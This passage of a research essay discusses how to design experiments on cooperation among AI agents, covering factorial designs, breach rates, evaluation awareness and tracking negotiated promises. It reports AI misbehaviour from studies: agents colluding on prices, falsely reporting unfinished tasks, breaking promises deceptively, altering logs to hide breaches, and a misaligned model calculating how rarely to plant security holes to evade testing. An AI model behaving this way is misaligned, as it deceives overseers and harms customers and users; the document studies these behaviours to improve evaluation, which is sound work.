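The other comparison keeps the settings fixed and changes the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a useful precedent, although it concerns people working with AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to speed up the same software. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. In a cooperation test, the experimenter would likewise assign runs to models at random, keeping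 the task, tools and limits the same.

Replacing every agent with a stronger model also gives each agent stronger partners. Some runs should therefore replace only one agent, to show how a stronger model behaves when its partners stay the same.

A factorial design combines the two comparisons by running every model at every autonomy level. The hypothetical breakdown rates from the first section fit into a small table:

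| | Supervised | Unsupervised | Effect of removing supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 5% | 6% | +1 point |
| Stronger model | 7% | 30% | +23 points |

The two effects in the last column differ by 22 points. This difference is the interaction, and it means that removing supervision matters far more for the stronger model. With no interaction, the stronger model's unsupervised rate would have been 8%. (Estimating an interaction reliably takes many more runs than estimating either effect alone.)

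Whether supervision and model strength interact can depend on the scale. Suppose removing supervision raises breakdowns from 2% to 4% for a weak model and from 20% to 40% for a strong one. The increase is 2 percentage points for the weak model and 20 for the strong one, but both rates double. Someone deciding whether to deploy the agents probably cares about the percentage-point increase, because it determines how many extra breakdowns to expect. The ratio is more useful for asking whether supervision works in the same way for both models. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results. They should also avoid set-ups where one model nearly always fails, since a rate of 95% can rise by only 5 points.

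Six settings with three levels each give 729 combinations per model, which is too many for most budgets. It seems sensible to begin with two conditions, one with every setting low and one with every setting high. If the results differ, the experimenter can lower one setting at a time from the high condition, then raise one at a time from the low condition. This takes 14 conditions per model, and both directions are necessary. If agents need both a private channel and access to the logs to hide a breach, removing either one from the high condition will change the result. But if either is enough by itself, removing one changes nothing, and the effect appears only when each is added separately to the low condition.

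### When something else changes too

The factorial design still doesn't separate a model's capability from its training. Newer models are trained differently, which may have made them more or less inclined to cooperate. Anthropic's translation experiment has this problem, since the model that nearly always reached a truce was both more capable and newer than the ones that rarely did. Researchers could instead vary capability within a single model by giving it more or less time to reason. Kang's experiment came close to this by varying only how the same Qwen model chose its moves. Researchers could also compare different sizes of model from one family, as long as the developer trained them in much the same way. If breakdowns change with capability in the same direction in several companies' families, one company's training is a less likely explanation. None of these methods fully isolates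 capability, because longer reasoning may also change which considerations a model acts on.

Longer runs also give agents more opportunities to break an arrangement, so more runs will contain a breach even if the agents' behaviour stays the same. Suppose agents have a 1% chance of breaking an arrangement each time they could gain by doing so. With 10 such opportunities per run, about 10% of runs will contain a breach. With 100, about 63% will. Reporting breaches per opportunity corrects for this. For the shared computing budget, every scheduled draw could count as one opportunity. Counting hours would be worse because faster models fit more actions into an hour. Counting should stop at the first breach in each run, since retaliation may change everything after it. If 8 of 20 runs contain a breach, and the 20 runs have 400 counted opportunities in total, the rate is 2%.

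Length can also have a real effect, for instance if agents gradually lose track of what they promised. To check, the experimenter can compare the rate over the first ten opportunities in short and long runs, then see whether it climbs later in the long ones. A difference in the first ten would suggest that the agents were responding to the length they expected. The total risk per run still belongs in the results, because a company that lets agents work for a week is exposed to all the opportunities that arise in that week.

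More tools make new kinds of breach possible. An agent that can only send messages can't kill a rival's processes, so not doing so isn't evidence of restraint. The fairest comparison counts only breaches that were possible at every level and reports the new kinds separately. Both counts are necessary because agents may switch from one kind to the other. For example, an agent that learns to alter the log might stop overdrawing openly, which would lower the first count even though the arrangement had got worse. Researchers could also show agents the same tools at every level, block some of them at the low level, and record any attempts to use those. Only the first attempt is comparable, since after that the agent knows the tool doesn't work.

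Recording attempts also helps show whether supervision changes what agents try to do or only blocks them, which breakdown rates alone can't show. Suppose the stronger model's breakdown rate is 7% with an approver and 30% without one. If the supervised agents also tried to break the arrangement in 30% of runs, the approver stopped about three-quarters of the attempts, and the agents were no more cooperative than they were without it. If they tried in only 7% of runs, supervision changed their behavior.

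## Which test settings predict behaviour in real use?

In these comparisons, the choice of setting can change the result as much as the choice of model. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, put five models into seven working situations and recorded how often each one helped or comforted another agent. Grok 4.3 ranked last for comforting an agent that was struggling with a mathematical proof, which it never did, but first for giving up its own place in a computing queue so that another agent could work.

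Nobody seems to have compared how the same agents cooperate in tests and in ordinary use, so the evidence on which test settings predict real behaviour is indirect.

### What each setting controls and hides

| Setting | What the experimenter controls | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | Exact payoffs, number of rounds, what each agent knows | Whether agents would think of defecting by themselves |
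| Shared-resource simulation | How fast the resource recovers, group size, messages | Any breach that the rules don't allow for |
| Social scenario in words | Roles, partners, incentives within the story | Whether agents would do what they describe |
| Workspace with real tools | Permissions, tasks, disturbances | The exact gain from defecting, and which detail caused a breakdown |

A matrix game gives each agent a short list of moves and a table of payoffs, as in the computer-swapping example. FAIRGAME, the framework that *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) extends, lets researchers change the payoffs, the language of the instructions and the personality each agent plays. Games also cost little enough to run that Affonso could test 25 models on 38 of them. But an agent can see from the list of moves that it can defect, while an agent in real use would have to notice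 that unprompted.

In a shared-resource simulation, such as the fishing lake, agents' choices affect how much is left later. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) goes further, using tasks borrowed from research on human teams. In one, each agent can make one shape cheaply but has orders only for other shapes, so it has to trade. Researchers can limit the agents' messages, hide their partners' balances or change the group size. After every action, each agent also answers questions about how the task stands and what its partners intend. The answers may help to explain a failure, but repeated questions about partners could change how an agent treats them, so some runs should leave the questions out.

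Social scenarios let agents try things their designers never thought of. An agent describes the action it will attempt, and a game master, usually another language model, decides what happens. But this means the outcome depends on the game master's judgement rather than on real consequences.

Workspaces with real tools come closest to ordinary use. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four environments in which simulated users' agents shared things like a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents that shared a budget, but food ordering improved most when the software stopped agents from ordering until they had read their messages. Results from one realistic workspace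 may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in another. The thresholds from the repeated game are also difficult to apply, because it is hard to quantify what an agent gains by overriding another user's food order.

### Tilli's case against classic games

In her post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tilli gives four reasons why cooperation in a classic game shouldn't make anyone confident about cooperation in the real world.

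The test games are too simple for their results to carry over to complex situations. But if they are made more complex, it becomes hard to tell an agent's willingness to cooperate from its general reasoning ability.

Her second objection is that agents respond to wording that has nothing to do with the payoffs, and that they have probably read about the prisoner's dilemma many times in training. Later work supports the point about wording. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, report that changing how they framed a task, or the role they suggested to a model, could dramatically change its behaviour. They expect any one set of results to have limited value for predicting behaviour elsewhere. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying every payoff by the same number affects cooperation,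 though this shouldn't matter to an agent that simply wants the highest score.

Third, the agents may not be pursuing their goals competently enough for "cooperation" or "defection" to mean much. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a game in which a group that contributes too little risks a collective loss, and varies how likely that loss is. Most of the five models contributed roughly their fair share at every level of risk, including zero, where contributing achieves nothing. These models would look like dependable cooperators in any test that never lowered the risk.

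The last objection is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which is called evaluation awareness. Tilli thinks this is especially likely in scenarios that look nothing like the work agents currently do.

The third objection should weaken as models get better at pursuing goals, but the fourth should get stronger, because the same skills help an agent work out what a tester wants to see. If a series of tests spans several generations of models, the early results could be misleading because of the third objection and the later results because of the fourth.

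### When the agent can recognise the test

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model to show how much an AI's ability to recognise tests could matter. In the model, a company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and will then use it 10,000 times, but only if no test reveals a deliberate security hole. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it would prefer to plant such holes once deployed.

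Suppose a misaligned assistant plants a security hole in 1% of its tasks, both in tests and in real use. Its chance of passing 1,000 tests is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. If the odds of misalignment were even before testing, a clean record reduces them to less than 1 in 20,000.

Now suppose the assistant can recognise tests. If it is misaligned, it behaves well in all 1,000 tests and plants holes afterwards. An aligned assistant would have the same test record, so the odds are still even, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't change them.

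The same numbers can be used for a case in between, where the assistant can't tell tests from real work but knows that one detected hole will prevent its deployment. If it plants a hole in each task with probability *p*, it expects to plant

10,000*p*(1 − *p*)^1000

holes in real use. This is highest at *p* = 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. At that rate the assistant passes every test 37% of the time, so a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to only 27%. Making tests indistinguishable from real work helps a great deal, but it doesn't bring back the reassuring answer from the first calculation. The reasoning is the same if the assistant is overdrawing a shared budget instead of planting holes.

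An agent can behave differently in tests without consciously deceiving anyone. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to remove fast-reproducing digital organisms by measuring reproduction in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce quickly in all the other episodes.

Language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and this can make their behaviour better or worse. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce reasoning by Claude 3.7, an older Anthropic model, which had read that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, then decided that this looked like a test of ethical behaviour and submitted the correct ones. Cassel and colleagues found explicit signs of such recognition in less than 1% of their transcripts. The true rate may be higher, because a model can recognise a test without writing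 that down, and the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning for four of the five models.

### Testing one property at a time

Tilli proposes measuring the properties that make cooperation more or less likely, instead of asking whether an agent is cooperative. Her list includes altruism, impartiality between partners, the ability to judge who is trustworthy, and keeping commitments even when this leaves the agent worse off. Some research would establish how each property affects the outcome when agents interact. In the fishing experiment, for instance, agents managed the lake more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did. Other research would measure how far a given agent has each property.

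Researchers can test a single property with many small tasks, which makes it easier to separate that property from reasoning skill and the effects of wording. At least some of those tasks can also look like ordinary work, so agents are less likely to recognise them as tests.

The weakness, which Tilli acknowledges, is that the predictions depend on having the right list of properties. If researchers leave out an important property or define one badly, their predictions may be wrong, however carefully they measure the rest. The properties also overlap, and an agent may show one of them in some groups but not in others.

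Tilli therefore keeps a role for full scenarios in testing predictions. For the code truce, researchers could first use unrelated tasks to measure how often each model keeps a promise that has become hard to keep. They would then write down which groups of models they expect to keep the truce before running the truce experiment. If models that scored well broke the truce, something missing from the list probably mattered.

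### The best evidence that games do predict

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) give the strongest reply to Tilli in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in six games. They then had teams of the same models work as scientists and checked whether behaviour in the games predicted the quality of the teams' reports.

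Each game had two groups of five players. In the weakest-link game, everyone's payoff depended on the lowest effort any player chose. In two other games, players took tokens from a shared pool, and one of these let them pay to punish players who took too much. A public goods game and a collective-risk game measured how much players contributed. In the O-ring game, each player drew on a common fund to improve its own work, and a single worthless contribution reduced the team's output to zero.

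In the science tasks, four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence on an artificial dataset, for example about animal populations, and wrote a joint report. All the teams drew on one pool of computing credits, and if it ran out, the report stayed incomplete. Kumar and colleagues varied the task, the budget, how much of the budget the agents could see and the size of the teams across 17,388 runs. An AI judge scored each report from 0 to 1 on accuracy (whether it reported the known findings), quality (such as specific numbers and statistical tests) and completeness (how many of seven sections it contained).

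More capable models might do better at both games and science, which would create a link unrelated to cooperation. The analysis therefore controlled for model size, three ability benchmarks and whether the model was a "thinking" version. The table shows how much the predicted score changes when a model's behaviour in a game is one standard deviation higher, with the other predictors held constant.

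| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort, weakest link | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Larger withdrawals, O-ring | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Larger withdrawals, shared pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (could be zero) |
| Larger withdrawals, shared pool with punishment | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Larger group contributions, public goods | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
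| Larger contributions, collective risk | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |

The effects on accuracy are small, at most 6.5 points on a 100-point scale. The effects on quality and completeness are often larger, but their directions don't easily fit a simple rule that cooperative models make better teams. For example, models that gave more to their group in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports.

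Kumar and colleagues find the most consistent pattern in the O-ring game, where models that withdrew more did worse on all three measures. In this game, the group does best only if each player withdraws 6 units, and withdrawing nothing is the selfish choice. Kumar and colleagues interpret small withdrawals as conserving a shared resource, but a small withdrawal could also be free-riding, depending on where a model starts.

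The two shared-pool games are so similar that models which take a lot in one probably take a lot in the other. A regression can then give the games large, opposite effects that mean little separately. For a model that takes more in both, the combined effect on quality is +0.131, which is more believable than either separate effect (+0.651 and −0.520).

The effective sample is also smaller than the number of runs, because each model has only one set of game results. The comparison is therefore between 41 models, with eleven measurements of each as predictors. The published equation has no separate term for other differences between models, so its margins of error are probably too narrow. Kumar and colleagues call the result a predictive association and don't claim that behaviour in the games causes better reports.

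In the study, prompts that asked agents to think about what others were thinking moved their play in the games slightly closer to the best result for the group. In the science tasks, the same prompts raised completeness by 0.023 but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. For this change at least, the improvement in the games mostly didn't carry over to the science tasks.

The models ranged from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. This wide range still excludes the most capable models now in use, which are better at planning and probably better at recognising a familiar game. Despite the controls, the same lack of skill may also make small models fail in both games and science. The agents in each team shared a goal, so the experiment couldn't show what agents acting for rival people or organisations would do.

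Games are still attractive for screening because all six take about 1.5 minutes to run, while one science run takes 10.4 minutes. I would use them to decide which models to give a longer test, but I wouldn't treat a good result as a substitute for that test.

### New scenarios and live use

A test can also mislead when developers have adapted their agents to it. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the Concordia contest, which kept its final scenarios secret to guard against this. Twenty-five teams wrote software to guide the same small model, Gemma 2, through stories about social problems such as haggling, a strike and an alliance between villages. They could practise on public scenarios, but the final evaluation used 14 unseen ones with unfamiliar partners.

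The average score was 0.426 out of a theoretical maximum of 1. Several contestants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, so they may have fitted the agents to those scenarios instead of making them better at cooperating in general. Because every team used one model with 9 billion parameters, the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Holding back scenarios is still worth copying.

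The contest arranged partners in two ways, and a model could easily pass under one and fail under the other. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the tested agent formed the majority and met a few outsiders. In "visitor" scenarios, the tested agent was in the minority. A resident test of the computing budget might put one greedy agent among nine copies of the tested model, to see whether the copies still show restraint. A visitor test would put one copy into a group that already has a working system for sharing, to see whether it adapts.

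In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested agents in conditions much closer to real use. In February 2026 they gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and unrestricted command-line access on isolated machines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make things go wrong. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret. Others passed unsafe practices to one another or reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

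The researchers designed the study to find out what can go wrong, and one example is enough to show that a failure is possible. We can't use it to estimate how often failures happen, because the researchers chose their attacks as they went along and didn't repeat them under controlled conditions. The setting also changed during the study. Scheduled tasks often failed until a software upgrade on 10 February, so an agent's apparent lack of initiative before then could have been due to a technical fault.

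Even after the upgrade, the agents rarely acted on their own. Their software woke them every 30 minutes and let them schedule their own work, but they usually asked people for instructions, and people started most of their actions. Their permissions alone would have suggested that they were highly autonomous. A live study therefore has to record how much independent work the agents actually do, or it may credit them with keeping an arrangement they had little opportunity to break. The study by Shapira and colleagues is most useful as a source of failures to build into controlled tests.

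### Why the mix of partners matters

Many experiments use copies of one model, partly because this is easy to arrange. The welfare-regard study by Cassel and colleagues gives a good reason to include partners that aren't copies. They define welfare regard as a tendency to give weight to another agent's good for its own sake. They could measure only behaviour that looked like welfare regard, such as sharing resources or offering comfort.

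On average across the settings, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own family better than other models, while Grok treated other Grok models worse. The averages for own-family and other-family partners differed by up to 13 percentage points. Within a single setting, one model's rate could vary by up to 75 points depending on its partner.

To find out why, the researchers told Claude that its partner was one model when it was really another. In a setting where agents competed for resources, Claude shared with GPT-5.5 in 51% of cases when GPT-5.5 was labelled as Opus 4.8, but with Opus 4.8 in only 15% of cases when it was labelled as GPT-5.5. Across all the combinations, the label had a clear effect and the actual model didn't.

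Asking Claude for its reasons would not have revealed that the partner's label affected whether it shared. It explained sharing with partners labelled Claude as "maximizing efficiency" in 76% of sessions. When the label named another model, it usually said it kept the resources because it needed to focus on its own task.

A test that used only copies of Claude, correctly labelled, could therefore overestimate how well Claude would share a computing budget with other companies' agents. The same test might underestimate how well Grok would share. The bias also varied with the situation, so a correction worked out in one setting can't simply be applied to another. Claude's bias was close to zero in two of the seven settings, and the gap in a third disappeared when the researchers repeated that part of the study.

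Experimenters should run groups of copies as well as mixed groups, and hide or swap the labels in some runs. They can also give two copies opposing goals. Perrault and Wilder point out that an agent that cares about its group should still cooperate then, while one that helps copies only because they share its goals should stop. If cooperation between copies collapses as soon as their goals differ, it probably won't last between agents that work for rival companies.

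### Checks to run on any setting

Rewording the game is the easiest check. Researchers can keep the payoffs of the computer-swapping game but present it as an exchange of delivery slots, rename the moves, reverse the order of the options and avoid words like "cooperate". If the cooperation rate ranges from 40% to 90% across these versions, the average depends mostly on which versions the researchers happened to write. Kumar and colleagues rewrote their formal instructions as ordinary prose and found no effect. But their new version still described abstract tokens and pools, so it was a weaker test than moving the game into a different story.

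Someone should also calculate the payoffs of each version separately, because mistakes are easy to make. The published instructions for Kumar and colleagues' public goods game tell players that their group has eight members when it has five. The error may be only in the appendix, but if players saw it, a contributed token would appear to return 0.25 tokens to the player instead of 0.4.

Next, researchers can keep the story but change the payoffs so that cooperating becomes the wrong choice. In the original game, an agent's own computer hour was worth 1 to it and the other agent's hour was worth 2, so both gained by swapping. If these values are reversed, two agents that swap get 1 each, and two that keep their own hours get 2 each. Keeping is then better for each agent and for the pair, whatever the other agent does. An agent that still hands over its hour is following the familiar story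 or a habit of being helpful, so its cooperation in the original game is weak evidence of how it responds to incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* applied the same idea by reducing the risk of a loss to zero.

The last check compares a version that looks like a test with one that looks like real work. Both should offer the same opportunities to break the arrangement. The first might have agents called Agent 1 and Agent 2, an empty file system and a notice that this is an evaluation. The second would have ordinary names, months of project files and some unrelated tasks before the one that matters. Researchers can show both versions to people or models outside the experiment and ask them to pick out the test. If they nearly always can, the second version needs to be more realistic.

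Suppose agents overdraw the shared budget in 2% of the obvious tests and 9% of the realistic ones. Recognising a test evidently changes how the agents behave, so 9% is the better guide to real use. It may still be too low, because some agents will have recognised the realistic tests too. Equal rates would be harder to interpret, since the signs of a test may not have affected the agents, or the agents may have recognised both kinds of test.

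## How can agreements that agents negotiate be tested?

A negotiated agreement has stated terms, so an experimenter can check each promise separately instead of waiting for a shared resource to run out. If four agents that share a computing budget agree to draw at most 25 credits a day each until Friday, drawing 30 would be a breach on Wednesday but not on Saturday. If they had instead settled into drawing about 20 credits a day each without discussing it, an experimenter couldn't tell whether an agent that drew 30 on Wednesday had broken the arrangement, because the agents never set a limit.

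*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a promise by six items: who owes it, to whom, what action, on what condition, within what period, and what would release the agent from it. In the budget example, each agent promises the other three that it will draw no more than 25 credits a day until Friday, unless they release it. Agents often leave some of these items unstated, so the experimenter needs to write rules in advance for filling the gaps. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reduces the guesswork by having agents write a contract that all of them can see and sign.

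### Following a promise from message to action

Promise tracking identifies what agents said they would do and compares it with what they then did. Tang and colleagues don't count offers ("want me to draft it?") or statements of ability ("I can set reminders") as promises. They also hide the agent's tools from the model that extracts the promises, so that it treats the same sentence the same way in every condition. In a test of autonomy, the person or model that labels the messages likewise shouldn't know how much freedom the agents had.

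The next step is to define what would fulfil each promise, before looking at what the agent did. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated supply contracts in plain English. A separate model then turned each contract into prices, quantities and dates that a program could compare with later deliveries and payments. Vague promises are harder to check. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) studied people playing Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, against Meta's AI system Cicero. In one game, Italy agreed to an alliance with Turkey and later betrayed it. The software for detecting broken promises missed this because Italy had never promised a particular move. It makes sense to count vague promises separately, since leaving them out would reward agents for being vague.

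The coder also makes mistakes, so people need to check a sample of its work. Wongkamjan and colleagues did this with about 4,800 messages. Of the broken promises their software reported, 51% were real, and it found 71% of all the real ones. At those rates, if the software reported 100 broken promises, 51 would be real and it would have missed another 21. The true total would be 72, and almost half of the individual reports would be wrong. Comparisons between groups are reliable only if the coder errs equally often in each, so the check should cover every model and every level of autonomy.

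Who does the checking also matters. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, had three experts label the tactics in 128 messages. Language models' labels matched the experts' moderately well, and better than paid crowd workers' labels did.

### Deceit, changed plans and error

An agent that breaks a promise may have lied when making it, changed its mind later, or intended to keep it but failed. Each explanation leads to a different guess about how the agent would behave with more freedom.

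Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded each player's intended moves before the players talked. This shows whether talking changed a player's plan, but doesn't by itself reveal deceit, because a player who promises something new may have been honestly persuaded. An experimenter could therefore ask each agent for a second private plan just after it makes a promise. If this plan contradicts the promise, the agent was probably deceiving its partner. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, includes a case of this kind in which Cicero made a commitment that it never intended to keep. If the plan matches the promise and the agent later does something else, something changed in between. (As with CollabSim's questions about partners, some runs should leave this out.)

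Reading an agent's reasoning is a weaker substitute. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models a promise to keep or break in simple games. When the models broke their promises, most of them usually showed no awareness of it in their reasoning. They may have overlooked the promise, or they may have left the thought out of their written reasoning.

Agents sometimes make promises they have no way to keep. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes can't keep a promise to send a reminder tomorrow. When Tang and colleagues tested four small open-weight models with no tools on requests for tasks like this, 45.9% of the replies contained an empty promise or a false claim to have done the task. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, was 4.4%. Such promises can distort a test of autonomy. Agents with more tools can keep more of their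 promises, so their breach rate could fall as autonomy rises even if they are no more trustworthy.

Agents also break promises because they forget them. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, had assistants in a simulated team chat promise to do something later, such as book a room once the agenda was final. With no policy on cancellations, the six models dropped between 8% and 64% of the promises that nobody had cancelled, partly because one type of request left out text that the assistant needed. A test of deliberate breach needs a similar control condition, in which the agent gains nothing by breaking its word, to estimate how many broken promises are due to forgetting.

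In other runs, a colleague to whom the assistant had promised nothing told it not to bother keeping its promise to someone else. GPT-6.1 Sol then dropped the promise 83% of the time. Whether this is a breach depends on who may release the agent from its promise, so the experimenter has to decide that in advance. By contrast, Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged cancellations from the person it had made the promise to, but still carried out the task in 69% of runs. When Wei and colleagues gave five models a running list of their own promises, four stopped carrying out cancelled tasks. Letting agents keep notes, one of the freedoms an autonomy test might vary, could therefore make them more reliable without changing their willingness to cooperate.

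Some breaches are accidental, because ingredients in the supply contracts could spoil or go missing on the way. Sajja and colleagues ran a program that complied whenever its partner did, and as a supplier it broke 2.8% of its contracts. Claude Opus 5 breached in 41.7% of games against the same kind of partner, so chance explains little of its rate. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classified 93.6% of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6% of suppliers'.

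### Agreements in games that only one side can win

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for a majority of the 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private, then write orders that all take effect at once and need not match what they promised.

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. To measure reliability, they ran eight games with each of four models playing France. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises and sorted them into four types, and another compared them with France's next orders. The table shows the percentage of each type that France broke.

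| Model | Not to interfere | Not to attack | To attack together | To support another's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4 | 18.9 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Mistral Small | 23.2 | 28.7 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3 | 25.3 | 34.1 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9 | 49.3 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

Average rates ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. Duffy and colleagues found no clear relation between these rates and model size. They tested only four models, and Google does not publish the size of one of them, so they were unlikely to detect a relation unless it was very strong.

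All four models broke promises to act much more often than promises to refrain from acting. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models make promises they can easily keep and break those that would limit them most. Some broken promises may also have been mistakes. The game rejected 6–14% of the models' orders in the main benchmark, and orders to support another unit were often invalid. A model that tried to help its ally but wrote an invalid order could appear to have broken its promise deliberately.

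A model's average rate also depends on which types of promise it makes. Weighting each rate by how often the model made that type of promise gives an average of about 51% for Kimi-K2 and 44% for Qwen3. But nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were to attack together, compared with a quarter of Qwen3's. With Qwen3's mix of promises, Kimi-K2's average would have been about 47%, so the difference in mix accounts for more than half of the gap.

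GPT-4o's coding of the messages is the weakest part of the study. Duffy and colleagues checked it only against other runs of GPT-4o, on 50 messages, and the runs agreed 84% of the time. This shows how consistent the coding is, but not whether it is correct. The study also looked only at the next set of orders, so it couldn't establish whether a promise about the following year was kept.

In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), models rarely accepted proposed agreements, so there were few to break. Two models at a time fought on a small map, each trying to destroy the other's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb. Across 54 matches between 15 models, they accepted 1 of 14 peace offers, 3 of 46 ceasefires and 3 of 59 ultimatums demanding surrender.

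The scoring explains much of this. A win was worth 3 points and a loss 0, while peace ended the match in a draw worth 1 point to each model. A model with probability *p* of winning would average 3*p* points by fighting on, so it should refuse peace if *p* is above 1/3. Two evenly matched models would average 1.5 points each by fighting, so peace would leave both worse off and wouldn't count as cooperation in the sense used here.

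Ceasefires had a different flaw, because they ruled out ordinary attacks for three turns but still let either side launch its bomb, for 31 units of uranium instead of the usual 25. A side that accepted one could not use the tanks that might have stopped the other side's bomb, and 46 of the 54 matches ended with a nuclear strike. Only one match ended in peace, after DeepSeek V4 Pro claimed to have the 25 units needed to launch when it had 24, and GLM 5.2, which had 11, accepted a draw. Ricci counted the offers that models accepted, which doesn't show whether they would have kept a longer agreement.

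Winner-takes-all rules therefore affect both results, because they make most offers of peace in *Age of LLM* unattractive and require every alliance in Diplomacy to end before someone can win alone. A betrayal rate of 50% in such a game is weak evidence of how agents will behave when they share a budget and can all finish their work. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) changes the scoring of the board game so that players can benefit from disarming together.

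The supply contracts are a better guide because both sides can profit from trade. Even so, models told to maximise their own payoff broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16–90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when acting as a customer, typically withholding the last payment after it had received all the goods. Making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't help. Telling the models not to be the first to break a contract, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the rates to 2.8–13.1%.

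### What a promise costs to keep

A low breach rate can mean that agents promise very little. Cicero broke commitments in 0.76% of its messages to people, far below the rates for France in the table. But Wongkamjan and colleagues measured broken commitments as a share of all messages, most of which probably contained no promise, while Duffy and colleagues measured them as a share of promises. An agent could bring the per-message rate down to zero by never committing to anything, so researchers should report the number of promises along with the share broken.

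Agents may also promise what they would have done anyway. The private plans recorded before negotiation help detect this, because an agent gives up nothing when it promises only what it had already planned to do.

Finally, the agent may never have had a reason to break its word. One game that Shi and colleagues used shows how to measure this. Suppose four agents share a lake and each may catch up to five fish, but if the total exceeds 12, the fish stock collapses and everyone gets nothing.

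- If each has promised to catch three, an agent that takes more gets nothing and one that takes fewer gets less. Keeping the promise costs it nothing.
- If each has promised to catch two, an agent can take five without causing a collapse. Keeping the promise costs it three fish.

In general, the cost of keeping a promise is the most an agent could get by breaking it, minus what it gets by keeping it, assuming that the others keep theirs. Shi and colleagues calculated this for every combination of promises in six games. Overall, the models broke 56.6% of their promises. Where they could gain without harming the group, they did so 72.9% of the time. Where they could gain at the group's expense, the figure was 38.4%. The overall rate hides this difference. (The researchers assigned the promises and told the models to maximise their payoff, so the results may not apply to promises that agents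 choose to make.)

Experimenters could record how much an agent would lose by keeping each promise when it falls due, then report breach rates separately for small and large losses. Suppose agents A and B make 100 promises each and keep all those that involve no loss. A has ten promises that involve a loss and breaks five of them. B has 60 and breaks 12. A's overall breach rate is 5% and B's is 12%, but A broke half of the promises that involved a loss and B broke only a fifth.

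The same problem arises when one agent is tested at two levels of autonomy, because more freedom may change which promises it makes as well as whether it keeps them. Some promises should therefore require the same sacrifice at both levels. Others should come to require a larger sacrifice after the agent has made them, for instance because an urgent task arrives. In a workspace without numerical payoffs, the experimenter may only be able to classify the sacrifice as none, small or large, perhaps by how much keeping the promise would delay the agent's own task.

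### At whose expense an agreement holds

An agreement that agents keep even when they could gain by breaking it may still harm people who had no say in it. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a market where each bought at the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. In theory, such sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once, and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

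When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Promise tracking would have found nothing in these runs, since there were no messages to search, so a fall in the number of agreements after a channel closes doesn't show that collusion has stopped. Matching prices don't prove collusion either, because sellers who compete hard also end up charging the same. The margin over the wholesale price is more informative, since it shows what the arrangement costs customers. Cooperation between agents can also harm outsiders more directly. Anderson describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents worked together to attack Hugging Face.

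An agreement can also harm the agents' own principals, as it did the users whose instructions agents gave up to settle the codebase conflict. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which tests whether an agent negotiating for someone respects five duties drawn from the law of agency. Suppose someone selling a bicycle tells an agent to accept any offer of $400 or more, ask first about offers between $300 and $400, and never go below $300. The table gives an example of how the agent could breach each duty.

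| Duty | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Loyalty | Selling for $280 |
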